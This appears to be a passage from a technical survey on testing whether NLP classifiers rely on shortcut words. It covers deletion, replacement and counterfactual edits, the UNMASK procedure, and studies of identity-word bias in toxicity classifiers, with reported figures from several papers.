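Suppose a classifier gives a post a probability of 0.90 for atheism, and the explanation highlights "posting" and "host". If removing these words lowers the probability to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.35. If keeping only these words gives 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. Another post might also score 0.90 but contain other header words that support the same prediction. Removing "posting" and "host" might then lower the probability only to 0.88, while keeping only those two words still gives 0.85. Comprehensiveness would be just 0.02, so the deletion test would miss the shortcut, but the sufficiency of 0.05 would still point to it.

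Both scores depend on how many words count as highlighted, so DeYoung and colleagues average them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also compute the scores for random rankings. On natural language inference with a BERT-based classifier, average comprehensiveness was 0.437 for LIME, 0.180 for gradients, 0.105 for attention weights and 0.081 for random rankings. An auditor needs the random score for comparison, because a drop of 0.105 might otherwise look like confirmation that the classifier relies on the highlighted words.

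The scores also depend on how the classifier reacts to incomplete texts. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to tell whether a text was whole, had lost its highlighted words, or consisted only of them. They put it in front of a film review classifier and returned extreme probabilities whenever it detected an incomplete text. Predictions and explanations for whole reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65. Few developers would build such a wrapper, but the result shows that a high score can come from how a model handles incomplete texts.

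A test can favour an explanation method that removes words in the same way as the test does. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, compared a method that deletes each word in turn with one that replaces it with words proposed by BERT. On film review sentences, the deletion method did better when the test deleted words, and the replacement method did better when the test used BERT's replacements. A single word's occlusion score is exactly the change that a deletion test measures, so an auditor who found a word by deleting it needs a different edit to confirm it.

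Some researchers instead delete the highlighted words from the training texts and train the classifier again. When Pham and colleagues deleted the 10% of words that occlusion ranked highest, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6%, compared with 89.2% after random deletions. The highlighted words were evidently informative about the labels. But as Hsia and colleagues point out, retraining produces a different model, so this result is weak evidence of what the original classifier used.

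### When deleting the words changes little

In *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models*, Vicentini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) tried the deletion test on fake-news classifiers for Brazilian Portuguese. They trained four versions of BERTimbau, a Portuguese BERT, on two news datasets, with and without very common words such as "de" ("of"). All four exceeded 95% accuracy. For 37 to 40 articles per classifier, the researchers removed the one to five words that LIME or integrated gradients ranked highest.

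In most cases, the classifiers' confidence barely changed. Removing LIME's top five words lowered one classifier's average confidence from 0.9679 to 0.9597. The exception was another classifier tested with LIME, whose average confidence fell from 0.9719 after three removals to 0.4973 after four.

Vicentini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use the text as a whole rather than a few keywords. That may be right, and it would fit the house style that Verma found in the Reuters articles. But LIME and integrated gradients may also have highlighted the wrong words, or the classifiers may have relied on other words once the highlighted ones were gone. Changes are also harder to see when probabilities are close to 1. If the probabilities are taken literally, a fall from 0.9679 to 0.9597 cuts the odds in favour of the prediction by about a fifth, from about 30 to 1 to 24 to 1.

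The study did not test the effect of removing five random words from the same articles, which would have shown whether the highlighted words mattered more than others. The sudden drop in the one exception should also be replicated. For the average over 37 articles to fall by 0.47 at a single step, about half of the articles would have had to change category when their fourth word was removed, which seems unlikely.

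Deleting a single word usually has a small effect. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, deleting one token lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film review sentences, 4.9 on inference pairs and 1.1 on a reading task with long passages. LIME's deletions, which remove about half of the tokens, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. An auditor who tests one word should therefore record changes in probability over many texts, because the predicted category will usually stay the same. The small drops also suggest that a text missing one word is still fairly normal input, so unnatural fragments are mostly a problem with larger deletions.

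### Replacing, inserting and rewriting

Replacing a word with another of the same kind keeps the sentence intact. If an auditor changes one director's name to another in a film review, the grammar, the length and the presence of a name stay the same, so a change in the output comes from the particular name. The new name may have an effect of its own, so the auditor needs to average over several replacements.

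Letting a language model choose the replacement can hide a classifier's reliance on a word. The replacement method in *Double Trouble* averages the classifier's output over BERT's proposals, which include the original word, weighted by their likelihood. In the phrase "stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979, so almost 98% of the average comes from the unchanged text. The measured change in probability therefore cannot exceed 0.021, however much the classifier depends on the word. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer, the scores of such predictable words stayed near zero.

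A language model used to replace a word may propose the original again, especially if the word is generic, since many generic words are easy to guess from context. For example, it would almost certainly restore "Posting" between "NNTP" and "Host". The auditor therefore has to exclude the original word from the proposals and accept a slightly less natural text.

An auditor can insert the word into texts of another category and check whether predictions shift towards the category where the word usually occurs. This test works even when the word is redundant in its usual texts. However, a stray word makes a text odd, and the classifier may react to the oddness.

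Removing and inserting a word correspond to the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency that Joshi and colleagues define for the correct label. Removing or inserting a word like "not" often changes the correct label, so a change in the classifier's output doesn't indicate a fault. To find out whether a classifier relies too heavily on "not", the auditor needs texts that contain the word but don't belong to the category it suggests.

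Texts written to defeat a shortcut can differ from the original data in other ways too. Joshi and colleagues show this with word overlap, which classifiers tend to treat as a sign of entailment. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, a BERT model was right 82.5% of the time when the pairs came from MultiNLI, but 12.9% of the time when they came from HANS, a test set built to defeat this shortcut. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so part of the failure on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar.

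Matched control words help separate the effect of a word from the effect of editing. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) compares the labels of sentences that use different words in similar contexts. In such contexts, "refreshing" goes with positive labels and "rare" with negative ones, so the choice of word matters. By contrast, if replacing "spielberg" mostly leaves the label unchanged, the name is probably spurious.

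Their comparison concerns the labels, but an auditor can apply the same idea to the classifier's output. Suppose inserting "posting" into 200 posts about Christianity raises the predicted probability of the atheism category by 0.15 on average, and inserting a control word, "sending", in the same places raises it by 0.04. Only the difference of 0.11 is specific to "posting". The random actors' names in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment served the same purpose as "sending" does here. Several control words are better than one because any single word may have its own link to a category.

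A counterfactual edit rewrites the text to remove the suspect word while keeping the text natural and its correct category unchanged. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested explanations of language models with such rewrites. The results were consistent across different rewrite generators, while other ways of replacing tokens gave inconsistent results. Natural input mattered most for models used without further training on the task. However, a natural rewrite usually changes more than the suspect word, and the new wording may give the classifier the same information in another form.

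### UNMASK, step by step

Ravuru and Srivastava built their UNMASK procedure around counterfactual edits. It starts from patterns in the data and does not use attributions, so it can find words that an explanation missed. Their main test used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MultiNLI.

GPT-4o read small batches from 5,000 training pairs, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns that seemed to recur. It had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One pattern returns true if the hypothesis contains "never", "no", "not" or another word from a list of negations. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description. After repairs and deduplication, 172 of the 625 proposals remained.

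For each pattern and category, Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of a table of counts at least as uneven as the real one if the two were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three categories there are 516 such tests, and about 26 would fall below 0.05 by chance if no pattern had any link to a label. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which

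p_k ≤ (k / m) · 0.05

and accepts the first k results. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results at or below 5%. The links also had to reappear in the 30% of the pairs that the researchers had set aside. From the survivors they chose ten patterns that scored well on a mix of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

The auditor next runs a quick screen of the trained classifier on pairs that contain the pattern but have a different label, such as neutral pairs with "not" in the hypothesis. If the classifier predicts contradiction more often for these pairs than for pairs without a negation, it may be relying on the negation. All ten patterns met this criterion for both models. This doesn't prove reliance, because neutral pairs with a negation may resemble contradictions in other respects.

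In the decisive step, GPT-4o removed the pattern from real pairs with as few changes as possible. Code that detects the pattern checked that it was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the new pair's label without being told the intended one. GPT-4o used the feedback to revise any edit that failed. In one example, the premise describes Nepalese temples in the pagoda style, and the hypothesis denies that they can take this form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead, so it still contradicts the premise.

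The effect of an edit is the change in the classifier's probability for the linked category:

Δp = p(edited pair) − p(original pair)

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The test compares the average change with its standard error. One full run for inference data cost about $10 in language model fees.

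### Results on inference data

The table shows the ten patterns. The changes are average percentage points for BERT over three training runs.

| Pattern | Linked category | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Δp | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
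| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT only |
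| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT therefore relied on nine patterns and RoBERTa on six. Word overlap has the largest effects, with some of the lowest odds ratios in the table.

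The last pattern in the table had far too few test cases. Ravuru and Srivastava put the chance that 27 pairs would reveal an effect of the observed size at 34%. That figure is for the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and at their own threshold of 0.01 the chance is only about 15%. An 80% chance would have required roughly 120 pairs.

The evidence that RoBERTa is unaffected is stronger for some patterns than for others. For "there is" combined with "no", the reported run gave a t-value of −0.11 on 78 pairs, which is practically no effect. For the pattern with "and" or "but", the value was −1.67, in the same direction as BERT's, so Ravuru and Srivastava's description of RoBERTa as immune is too strong for that pattern.

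The edits need checking, because a classifier should change its output when the correct label changes. One reviewer examined 100 accepted edits, half from inference data and half from online comments. The correct label stayed the same in 94 (45 of the 50 inference pairs and 49 of the 50 comments), and the pattern was gone in 98. Most of the faulty inference edits had softened the text slightly, for example by changing "never" to "rarely".

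Even a few such errors can matter. If one edit in ten changed the label and the probability then fell by 80 points, the average would drop by 8 points even if the model used no shortcut. That is about as large as the drop for negation words. This is a worst case, since a shift from "never" to "rarely" is subtle. Label changes are also an unlikely explanation for the patterns that affected only BERT, because both models received the same edited pairs and RoBERTa, the more accurate one, should have reacted at least as strongly to a real change of label.

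### Why the sentiment words seemed to have no effect

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on film reviews, with one BERT classifier for SST-2 and another for IMDB. The ten patterns from each dataset were lists of opinion words such as "superb", "excellent" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five lists on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough texts to test, and none passed. The average change was −0.3 percentage points on SST-2 and −0.7 on IMDB.

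They had expected this result and see it as a sign that the test works. They argue that the procedure should not flag sentiment words as shortcuts, because these words express what the label records. In an appendix, they go further and describe the lists as correlations "that models have learned to ignore".

The test cannot support that second claim. Each edit had to remove "terrible" while keeping the review negative. GPT-4o was told not to swap in a synonym, but it could rephrase, and an IMDB review of some 230 words usually contains other negative words. Even a classifier that relies heavily on "terrible" will give the same answer if "waste of time" is still there. The result shows that the classifier doesn't need these particular words when the rest of the review expresses the same opinion.

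One of the paper's experiments, however, suggests that the classifier did use information connected with the words in the eight IMDB lists. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions linked to those lists from the classifier's internal representation, accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. They note that this is a much cruder intervention than removing words.

Replacing "terrible" with a neutral word would directly test whether the classifier relies on it, but would also change the correct label. The correct label also changes in Eisenstein's example of "amazing" and "greasy". If the output changed, the auditor would know that the classifier uses the word, but would still have to decide whether that use is a fault.

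Results on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, also suggest that removing words central to the task can have an effect. Removing "idiot", "stupid" and similar insults lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, the largest change in the study. Insults are as close in meaning to "toxic" as "terrible" is to "negative", so the effect is probably larger here because a comment contains fewer other words that support the same prediction.

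### Toxicity patterns and repairs

All ten patterns from CivilComments passed on both models. Six contained identity words, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points in the reported run. Frequent use of "you" accounted for 40 points and interjections for 24.

These figures overstate the effect of single patterns, because each edit removed as many of the patterns in a comment as possible and each pattern received credit for the whole change. In a stricter test, GPT-4o removed only the pattern being tested. Interjections failed this test on BERT (p = 0.068), and the other nine passed.

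Ravuru and Srivastava call their effects upper bounds on each pattern's contribution. This holds as long as the patterns push the output in the same direction and nothing in the new wording replaces them. In the Nepalese example, "cannot" replaced a negation from the list, so the measured change may be smaller than the classifier's full reliance on negation. The procedure also has no control edits, which would show how much the output moves when GPT-4o rewrites a part of the same text that contains none of these patterns.

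If the patterns are real shortcuts, training against them should improve results on texts where they mislead. Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to rebalance the training data or adjust the training, and obtained these accuracies with the best method in each case:

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | BERT | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| HANS | RoBERTa | 74.5% | 78.6% |
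| CivilComments, worst group | BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| CivilComments, worst group | RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |

Each group contains the toxic or non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities, and the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy. An earlier method that used human labels for these groups reached 70.1%. BERT's gain on HANS supports the finding that it relied on word overlap.

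There is weaker evidence that confirming patterns improves repairs. Leaving out the interjection pattern raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, but results varied by about two points between training runs. A smaller reaction to edits also doesn't guarantee a better model. A repair that retrained only BERT's final layer cut the average effect of the edits by 62%, but it lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points without a compensating gain on HANS.

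UNMASK can only find patterns that fit into a line of code. Topic and writing style do not, so it would probably miss most of what the fake-news classifier learned from the Reuters articles. It also cannot show that a model relies on a pattern until someone runs the edits. In one subset of RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, the first stages linked answers of more than 300 words to rejection, with an odds ratio of 6.39. Ravuru and Srivastava tested no model on those answers, so the result describes only the data.

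### Combining the three kinds of evidence

An auditor may have a word's count in the training data, its attribution, and the result of editing it. A well-controlled edit is the most direct evidence that the classifier relies on the word. If the edit doesn't change the prediction, the auditor can rule out reliance only if the edit was tested on enough texts and no other word in them could have kept the prediction the same. In the table, "linked" means that the word is associated with the category in the training data, and "output changes" means that editing the word changes the prediction more than making the same edit to control words.

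| Linked in the data? | High attribution? | Output changes? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The classifier relies on the word. If the word is generic, this is a shortcut. For a word like "not", test whether the classifier neglects the rest of the text. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The attribution may be a false alarm, or other words may take over. Remove related words together and insert the word into texts of another category. |
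| Yes | No | Yes | The classifier relies on the word and the explanation missed it. |
| Yes | No | No | The classifier probably ignores the correlation, provided that the edits covered enough texts and related words. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The classifier relies on the word without a simple link in the data. The word may cancel noise, like "policy" in the complaints example, or the association may come from pre-training. |
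| No | Yes | No | The explanation is probably misleading. Repeat it with other settings and another method. |
| No | No | Yes | Check the edit for a changed label or unnatural wording. If the effect persists, the explanation missed the word. |
| No | No | No | There is no sign of reliance in the texts tested. |

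## Do explanations find toxicity predictions that depend on identity words?

Early versions of a toxicity classifier for Wikipedia's discussion pages gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments that human raters had labelled as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005).

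"Homosexual" was four times as common in toxic comments as in all comments and "muslim" was twice as common, while "atheist" was no more common. People attack some groups by name more than others, and these comments contained few harmless mentions of those groups. The network could have learned to tell attacks from harmless mentions, but with so few of the latter, treating the word itself as toxic caused hardly any training errors.

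The harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If it removes every comment above a certain score, gay people can't describe themselves there, and everyone finds it harder to discuss the subject. Dixon and colleagues point out that a site that reviews the highest-scoring comments first, before publishing anything, might publish harmless comments containing "gay" sooner than others.

To measure the bias, they put 51 identity words into template sentences, such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything", and compared each word's false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences that the classifier calls toxic) with the overall rate. To balance the training data for the most affected words, they then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles. This reduced the sum of the differences by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages raised it by 5%, so the reduction came from the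 balancing rather than the extra data.

The problem persists in newer systems. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a comment about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents as harmful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited the filters that clean training data and the guardrail models that screen chatbot conversations. Both the filters and the guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. People would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged.

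### An early attempt to find and reduce the effect

Dixon and colleagues chose their 51 words by hand. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues instead took 25 identity words from the most heavily weighted features of a simple word-count classifier. They used explanations to check whether BERT also relied on such words. Their main dataset came from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech.

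Their explanation method, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), is a form of occlusion meant to separate the effect of a word w from that of its neighbours. A language model generates alternative neighbouring words. For each version of the text, SOC replaces w with padding and records how much the classifier's hate score falls. The attribution φ(w) is the average fall.

The 20 words with the highest average scores across the test posts included "jews", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim" alongside slurs. "Nitrous" and "niro" were also among them. Both begin with the same two letters as a racial slur, so BERT may have split all three words into pieces and reacted to the piece they share.

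For a test outside Gab, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contain the identity words, and assumed that none were hateful. BERT labelled 22% of them as hate speech. To reduce this, they added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)², summed over the identity words w in the text

L′ is the usual classification loss, and α sets how strongly training pushes the attributions of identity words towards zero. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated most of the experiments with the original code:

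| BERT classifier trained on Gab posts | F1 on Gab, original | Accuracy on articles, original | F1 on Gab, repeated | Accuracy on articles, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.9 | 77.8% | 60.1 | 70.5% |
| Identity words deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8% | 57.8 | 84.4% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% | 64.2 | 74.6% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% | – | – |

Both teams found that the weaker penalty reduced false alarms in Gab-trained models without hurting hate speech detection, though deleting the words reduced them more. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, accuracy on the articles rose from 92.3% to 95.4% in the original experiment with α = 1 but fell from 91.9% to 90.9% in the repetition. These figures vary by several points between training runs, so the Stormfront gain may have been due to chance.

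After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the attribution ranking, while "blamed" and "poisoned" rose. The drop is weak evidence that the model is fairer, because training pushed those scores down directly. The newspaper articles are a better test because the penalty did not act on them directly.

Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) argue in *SS-BERT* that a classifier should not ignore identity words, because whether a comment attacks a group often depends on which group it names. Their model combines the presence of an identity word with an estimate of how subjective the comment is, and its F1 was up to 1.91% better than that of the model with the SOC penalty. Kennedy and colleagues share part of this concern. They chose SOC because penalizing an identity word's isolated effect should still let the model use the word in context.

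### Swapping one group for another

Kennedy and colleagues used one family of explanations and a few dozen words. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, and prompted three decoder-only models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to answer whether a comment was toxic. They tested 16 variants of common explanation methods, but not LIME.

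The comments came from two datasets, CivilComments and Jigsaw. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers note the identities mentioned in the CivilComments comments, as described in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Both sets of comments were written on the same commenting platform, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other websites. Wang and colleagues kept comments that mention one group by race (black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments that use slurs, since a slur can be good evidence of toxicity.

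They define two quantities for each comment. Sensitive token reliance is the attribution of the identity word with the largest score, ignoring minus signs when choosing it. Individual unfairness is the change in the output when the comment names another group:

IU(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x with group g′) over the other groups g′ |

Here f is the probability of the category that the classifier predicted for the original comment.

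Suppose a classifier gives the invented comment "Our Muslim neighbours told us about Islam over dinner" a 0.60 probability of being harmless. The probability is 0.90 with Christian words in place of the Muslim ones and 0.80 with Jewish words. The average of those two is 0.85, so the individual unfairness is |0.60 − 0.85| = 0.25. If removing "Muslim" raises the probability to 0.78 and removing "Islam" raises it to 0.65, their occlusion scores are −0.18 and −0.05, and the sensitive token reliance is −0.18.

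Individual unfairness can miss bias in two ways. If the classifier gave all three versions 0.60 but gave the same comment 0.90 with no mention of religion, the unfairness would be zero, even though the classifier treats every religious word as a sign of toxicity. It would also be zero if the Christian version scored 0.90, the Jewish one 0.30 and the third 0.60, because the first two average 0.60. The second problem can't occur for race or gender, where the study has only two groups.

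On CivilComments, swapping the group changed BERT's output by an average of 3.2 percentage points for race, 0.7 for gender and 1.3 for religion. For Qwen3-4B, the averages were 2.6, 2.4 and 3.3.

### Which scores track unfair predictions

Wang and colleagues tested whether comments with high sensitive token reliance also have high individual unfairness. They calculated the correlation separately for each group and predicted category, then averaged the absolute values. The table shows this average for race on CivilComments, next to each method's comprehensiveness in percentage points (the fall in probability when the highest-scoring words are removed).

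| Explanation | BERT: correlation | BERT: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, minus signs dropped | 0.66 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 22.5 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.2 | 0.27 | 20.1 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 4.5 | 0.14 | 10.3 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 4.8 | 0.25 | 12.3 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.7 | 0.04 | 14.2 |
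| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 4.8 | 0.32 | 12.3 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 11.4 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.1 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 11.5 |

"L2" scores use the norm and "mean" scores the average. DecompX traces each token's contribution through the layers of models like BERT.

Occlusion and the L2 scores did well across the models and types of bias. The gap between the L2 and mean versions of the gradient matches what Bastings and colleagues found with planted tokens on BERT, and extends it to decoder-only models. The L2 version tied for the highest correlation on Qwen3-4B, but a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness between comments (0.32² ≈ 0.10), compared with 44% for the best method on BERT. So for a prompted language model, a single attribution is weak evidence that a particular prediction is unfair.

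The most faithful methods were not the best at finding bias. DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness on BERT but tracked unfairness much less well than occlusion. Using the absolute values of occlusion scores cut comprehensiveness from 13.2 to 0.8 but slightly improved their correlation with unfairness. Comprehensiveness fell because the top-ranked words then included both words that support the prediction and words that oppose it, and removing both leaves the output roughly unchanged. The correlation did not suffer because the direction of an identity word's effect does not matter for detecting bias.

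Wang and colleagues give two other reasons for the mismatch. Comprehensiveness depends on the scores of all words, not just the identity words used in their test, and it is computed by removing words, whereas their test swaps them. They therefore advise against choosing a method for a bias audit by its general faithfulness score. An audit still needs a score that is faithful for a single word, which an average over whole texts doesn't measure.

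### Language models and people as judges

A developer could also ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. After Qwen3-4B had classified 4,000 comments that mention race, Wang and colleagues asked it whether stereotypes had influenced each answer. It flagged 86. Swapping the racial group in the comment changed those predictions by 0.065 percentage points on average, against 2.59 for the rest, so the flagged predictions were fairer. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did better. It flagged 399 predictions, which changed by 4.42 points on average, against 2.35 for the rest.

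In a second test, the models had to pick the five words that mattered most. The average unfairness was 3.55 points when Qwen3-4B's list included an identity word and 1.49 when it didn't. By comparison, splitting the comments in half by the gradient norm of their identity words gave averages of 5.02 and 0.09.

That last split looks almost perfect, but part of it may reflect the classifier's confidence rather than identity words. When a classifier converts a raw score into a probability p with the logistic function, the slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the raw score. This factor is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. If the gradients are those of the probability, every word in a confidently classified comment gets a tiny gradient, and swapping the group hardly changes the probability either. Sorting by gradient could then largely amount to sorting by confidence. Wang and colleagues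 found that raw scores worked better than normalised ones, which fits this explanation. Ranking the same comments by the classifier's confidence, or by the gradient of a neutral word, would show how much the identity word adds.

People can also use the scores, at least when they know which bias to look for. Six annotators saw explanations for 48 comments and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when they saw occlusion scores without minus signs, and at 0.34 when the signs were included. The correlation was 0.12 for the L2 version of gradient times input, which they had rated the easiest to interpret. The sample is too small to rank the methods, but these results are another reason not to choose an explanation by how clear it looks.

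Explanations can also look more sensible for some groups than for others. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) compared attributions with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for calling a post hateful. Agreement differed between groups, and making the predictions fairer did not by itself remove the gap.

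### Why the same scores cannot pick the fairest model

To test whether explanations can help a developer choose the least biased version of a classifier, Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each fine-tuned model (the default and six made with earlier bias-reduction methods) and four ways of prompting each decoder-only model. For each one, they averaged the size of the sensitive token reliance over a validation set of 200 or 500 comments and checked whether this predicted average unfairness on the test set.

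No explanation method did so consistently. Measuring unfairness directly on the validation set by swapping the groups worked better, and it ranked the versions of the decoder-only models perfectly. Neither approach could predict which version would have the smallest gap in error rates between groups.

This result is compatible with the earlier one, because the first test compares comments within one model and the second compares averages across models. Here are two invented models and two comments:

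| | Reliance | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, comment 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model A, comment 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Model B, comment 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Model B, comment 2 | 30 | 3 |

Within each model, the comment with the higher reliance is the more unfair one. But model B has ten times the average reliance of model A and half the unfairness, so a developer who chose the model with the lower attributions would choose the more unfair one. This happens because attributions have no common scale across models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the methods for reducing bias change this scale as well as the model's behaviour.

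### Training against the attributions

Wang and colleagues penalised the attributions of identity words during training, as Kennedy and colleagues had done, but with more explanation methods. This reduced several kinds of bias with little loss of accuracy. For racial bias in a BERT classifier, a penalty based on integrated gradients cut the gap between the groups' false negative rates (the share of toxic comments the classifier misses) from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gap in false positive rates grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even when Wang and colleagues chose the penalty strength to favour that measure.

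The strength of the suppression matters a great deal. An earlier study by Dimanov and colleagues found that suppressing attributions could make a model less fair. Wang and colleagues think their result differed because they chose the strength based on both fairness and accuracy, not accuracy alone.

Counterfactual data augmentation, an older method that adds copies of the training comments with the groups swapped, reduced individual unfairness further. On its own, it lowered BERT's average unfairness for race from between 3 and 4 points to about 0.5, compared with about 1.5 for the best result with a penalty on gradient times input alone. Combining the two methods lowered it to 0.001, at which point the classifier practically ignores which group a comment names, the outcome that Zhao and colleagues warn about.

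A classifier that treats comments the same when their identity words are swapped can still have different error rates for different groups. In one comparison, data augmentation cut the average unfairness for race from 3.2 to 0.5 points but widened the gap in false positive rates from 0.5 to 5.9 points and the gap in false negative rates from 10.0 to 18.5. Real comments about two groups differ in more than the group's name, and those other differences can lead a classifier to make more mistakes on comments about one group.

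A model trained to have low attributions might only look fair. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated the detection test on BERT models trained with each penalty. Occlusion and most L2 scores still tracked unfair predictions about as well as before. Attention weights did much worse, especially on models whose training had penalised attention, and integrated gradients also did worse after gradient-based penalties. An auditor should therefore avoid explaining a model with the method whose scores its developers penalised in training. These models were trained to be fairer, however, so the result doesn't show that occlusion would detect a bias that a developer was deliberately hiding.

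### When praise still raises the toxicity score

Methods like LIME and SHAP score the individual words in a text. Sentiment is not a word, so these scores can't show whether a classifier treats praise and insults differently depending on whom they concern. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Towards Procedural Fairness* using a concept-based explanation, which measures how a model responds to an idea that the auditor defines through examples. They tested a public RoBERTa toxicity classifier that its developers had already trained to reduce identity bias.

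They defined very positive sentiment, for instance, by putting 100 adjectives such as "wonderful" into the sentence "They are ...". RoBERTa represents each sentence as a list of numbers, and the average over 50 random examples gives a direction v in the space of such lists. For an ordinary tweet with representation r, the method calculates the slope of the classifier's output h in that direction:

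S = ∇h(r) · v

A positive slope means moving the tweet slightly towards the concept makes the toxicity label more likely. The concept's score is the share of 1,000 random tweets with a positive slope, averaged over 100 versions of v.

| Sentence pattern | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people are ... | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women are ... | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
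| Muslims are ... | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people are ... | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people are ... | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

For "these people", the toxicity label responds to negative adjectives and not to positive ones, as it should. For gay people and Black people, even strong praise pushes nearly every tweet towards the toxic label. For disabled people, negative adjectives scored only 0.01, so the classifier may fail to protect this group from insults. An auditor looking for suspiciously high attributions would probably miss this problem, because here the attribution is too low.

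The scores measure how often the output rises, not by how much, so 0.93 could come from many tiny increases. The test also covers only one sentence pattern and needs access to the model's internal representations. Its clearest advantage is that the auditor does not have to label sentences as toxic or harmless, which would be difficult for fragments like "They are terrible".

### What an explanation adds to a known word list

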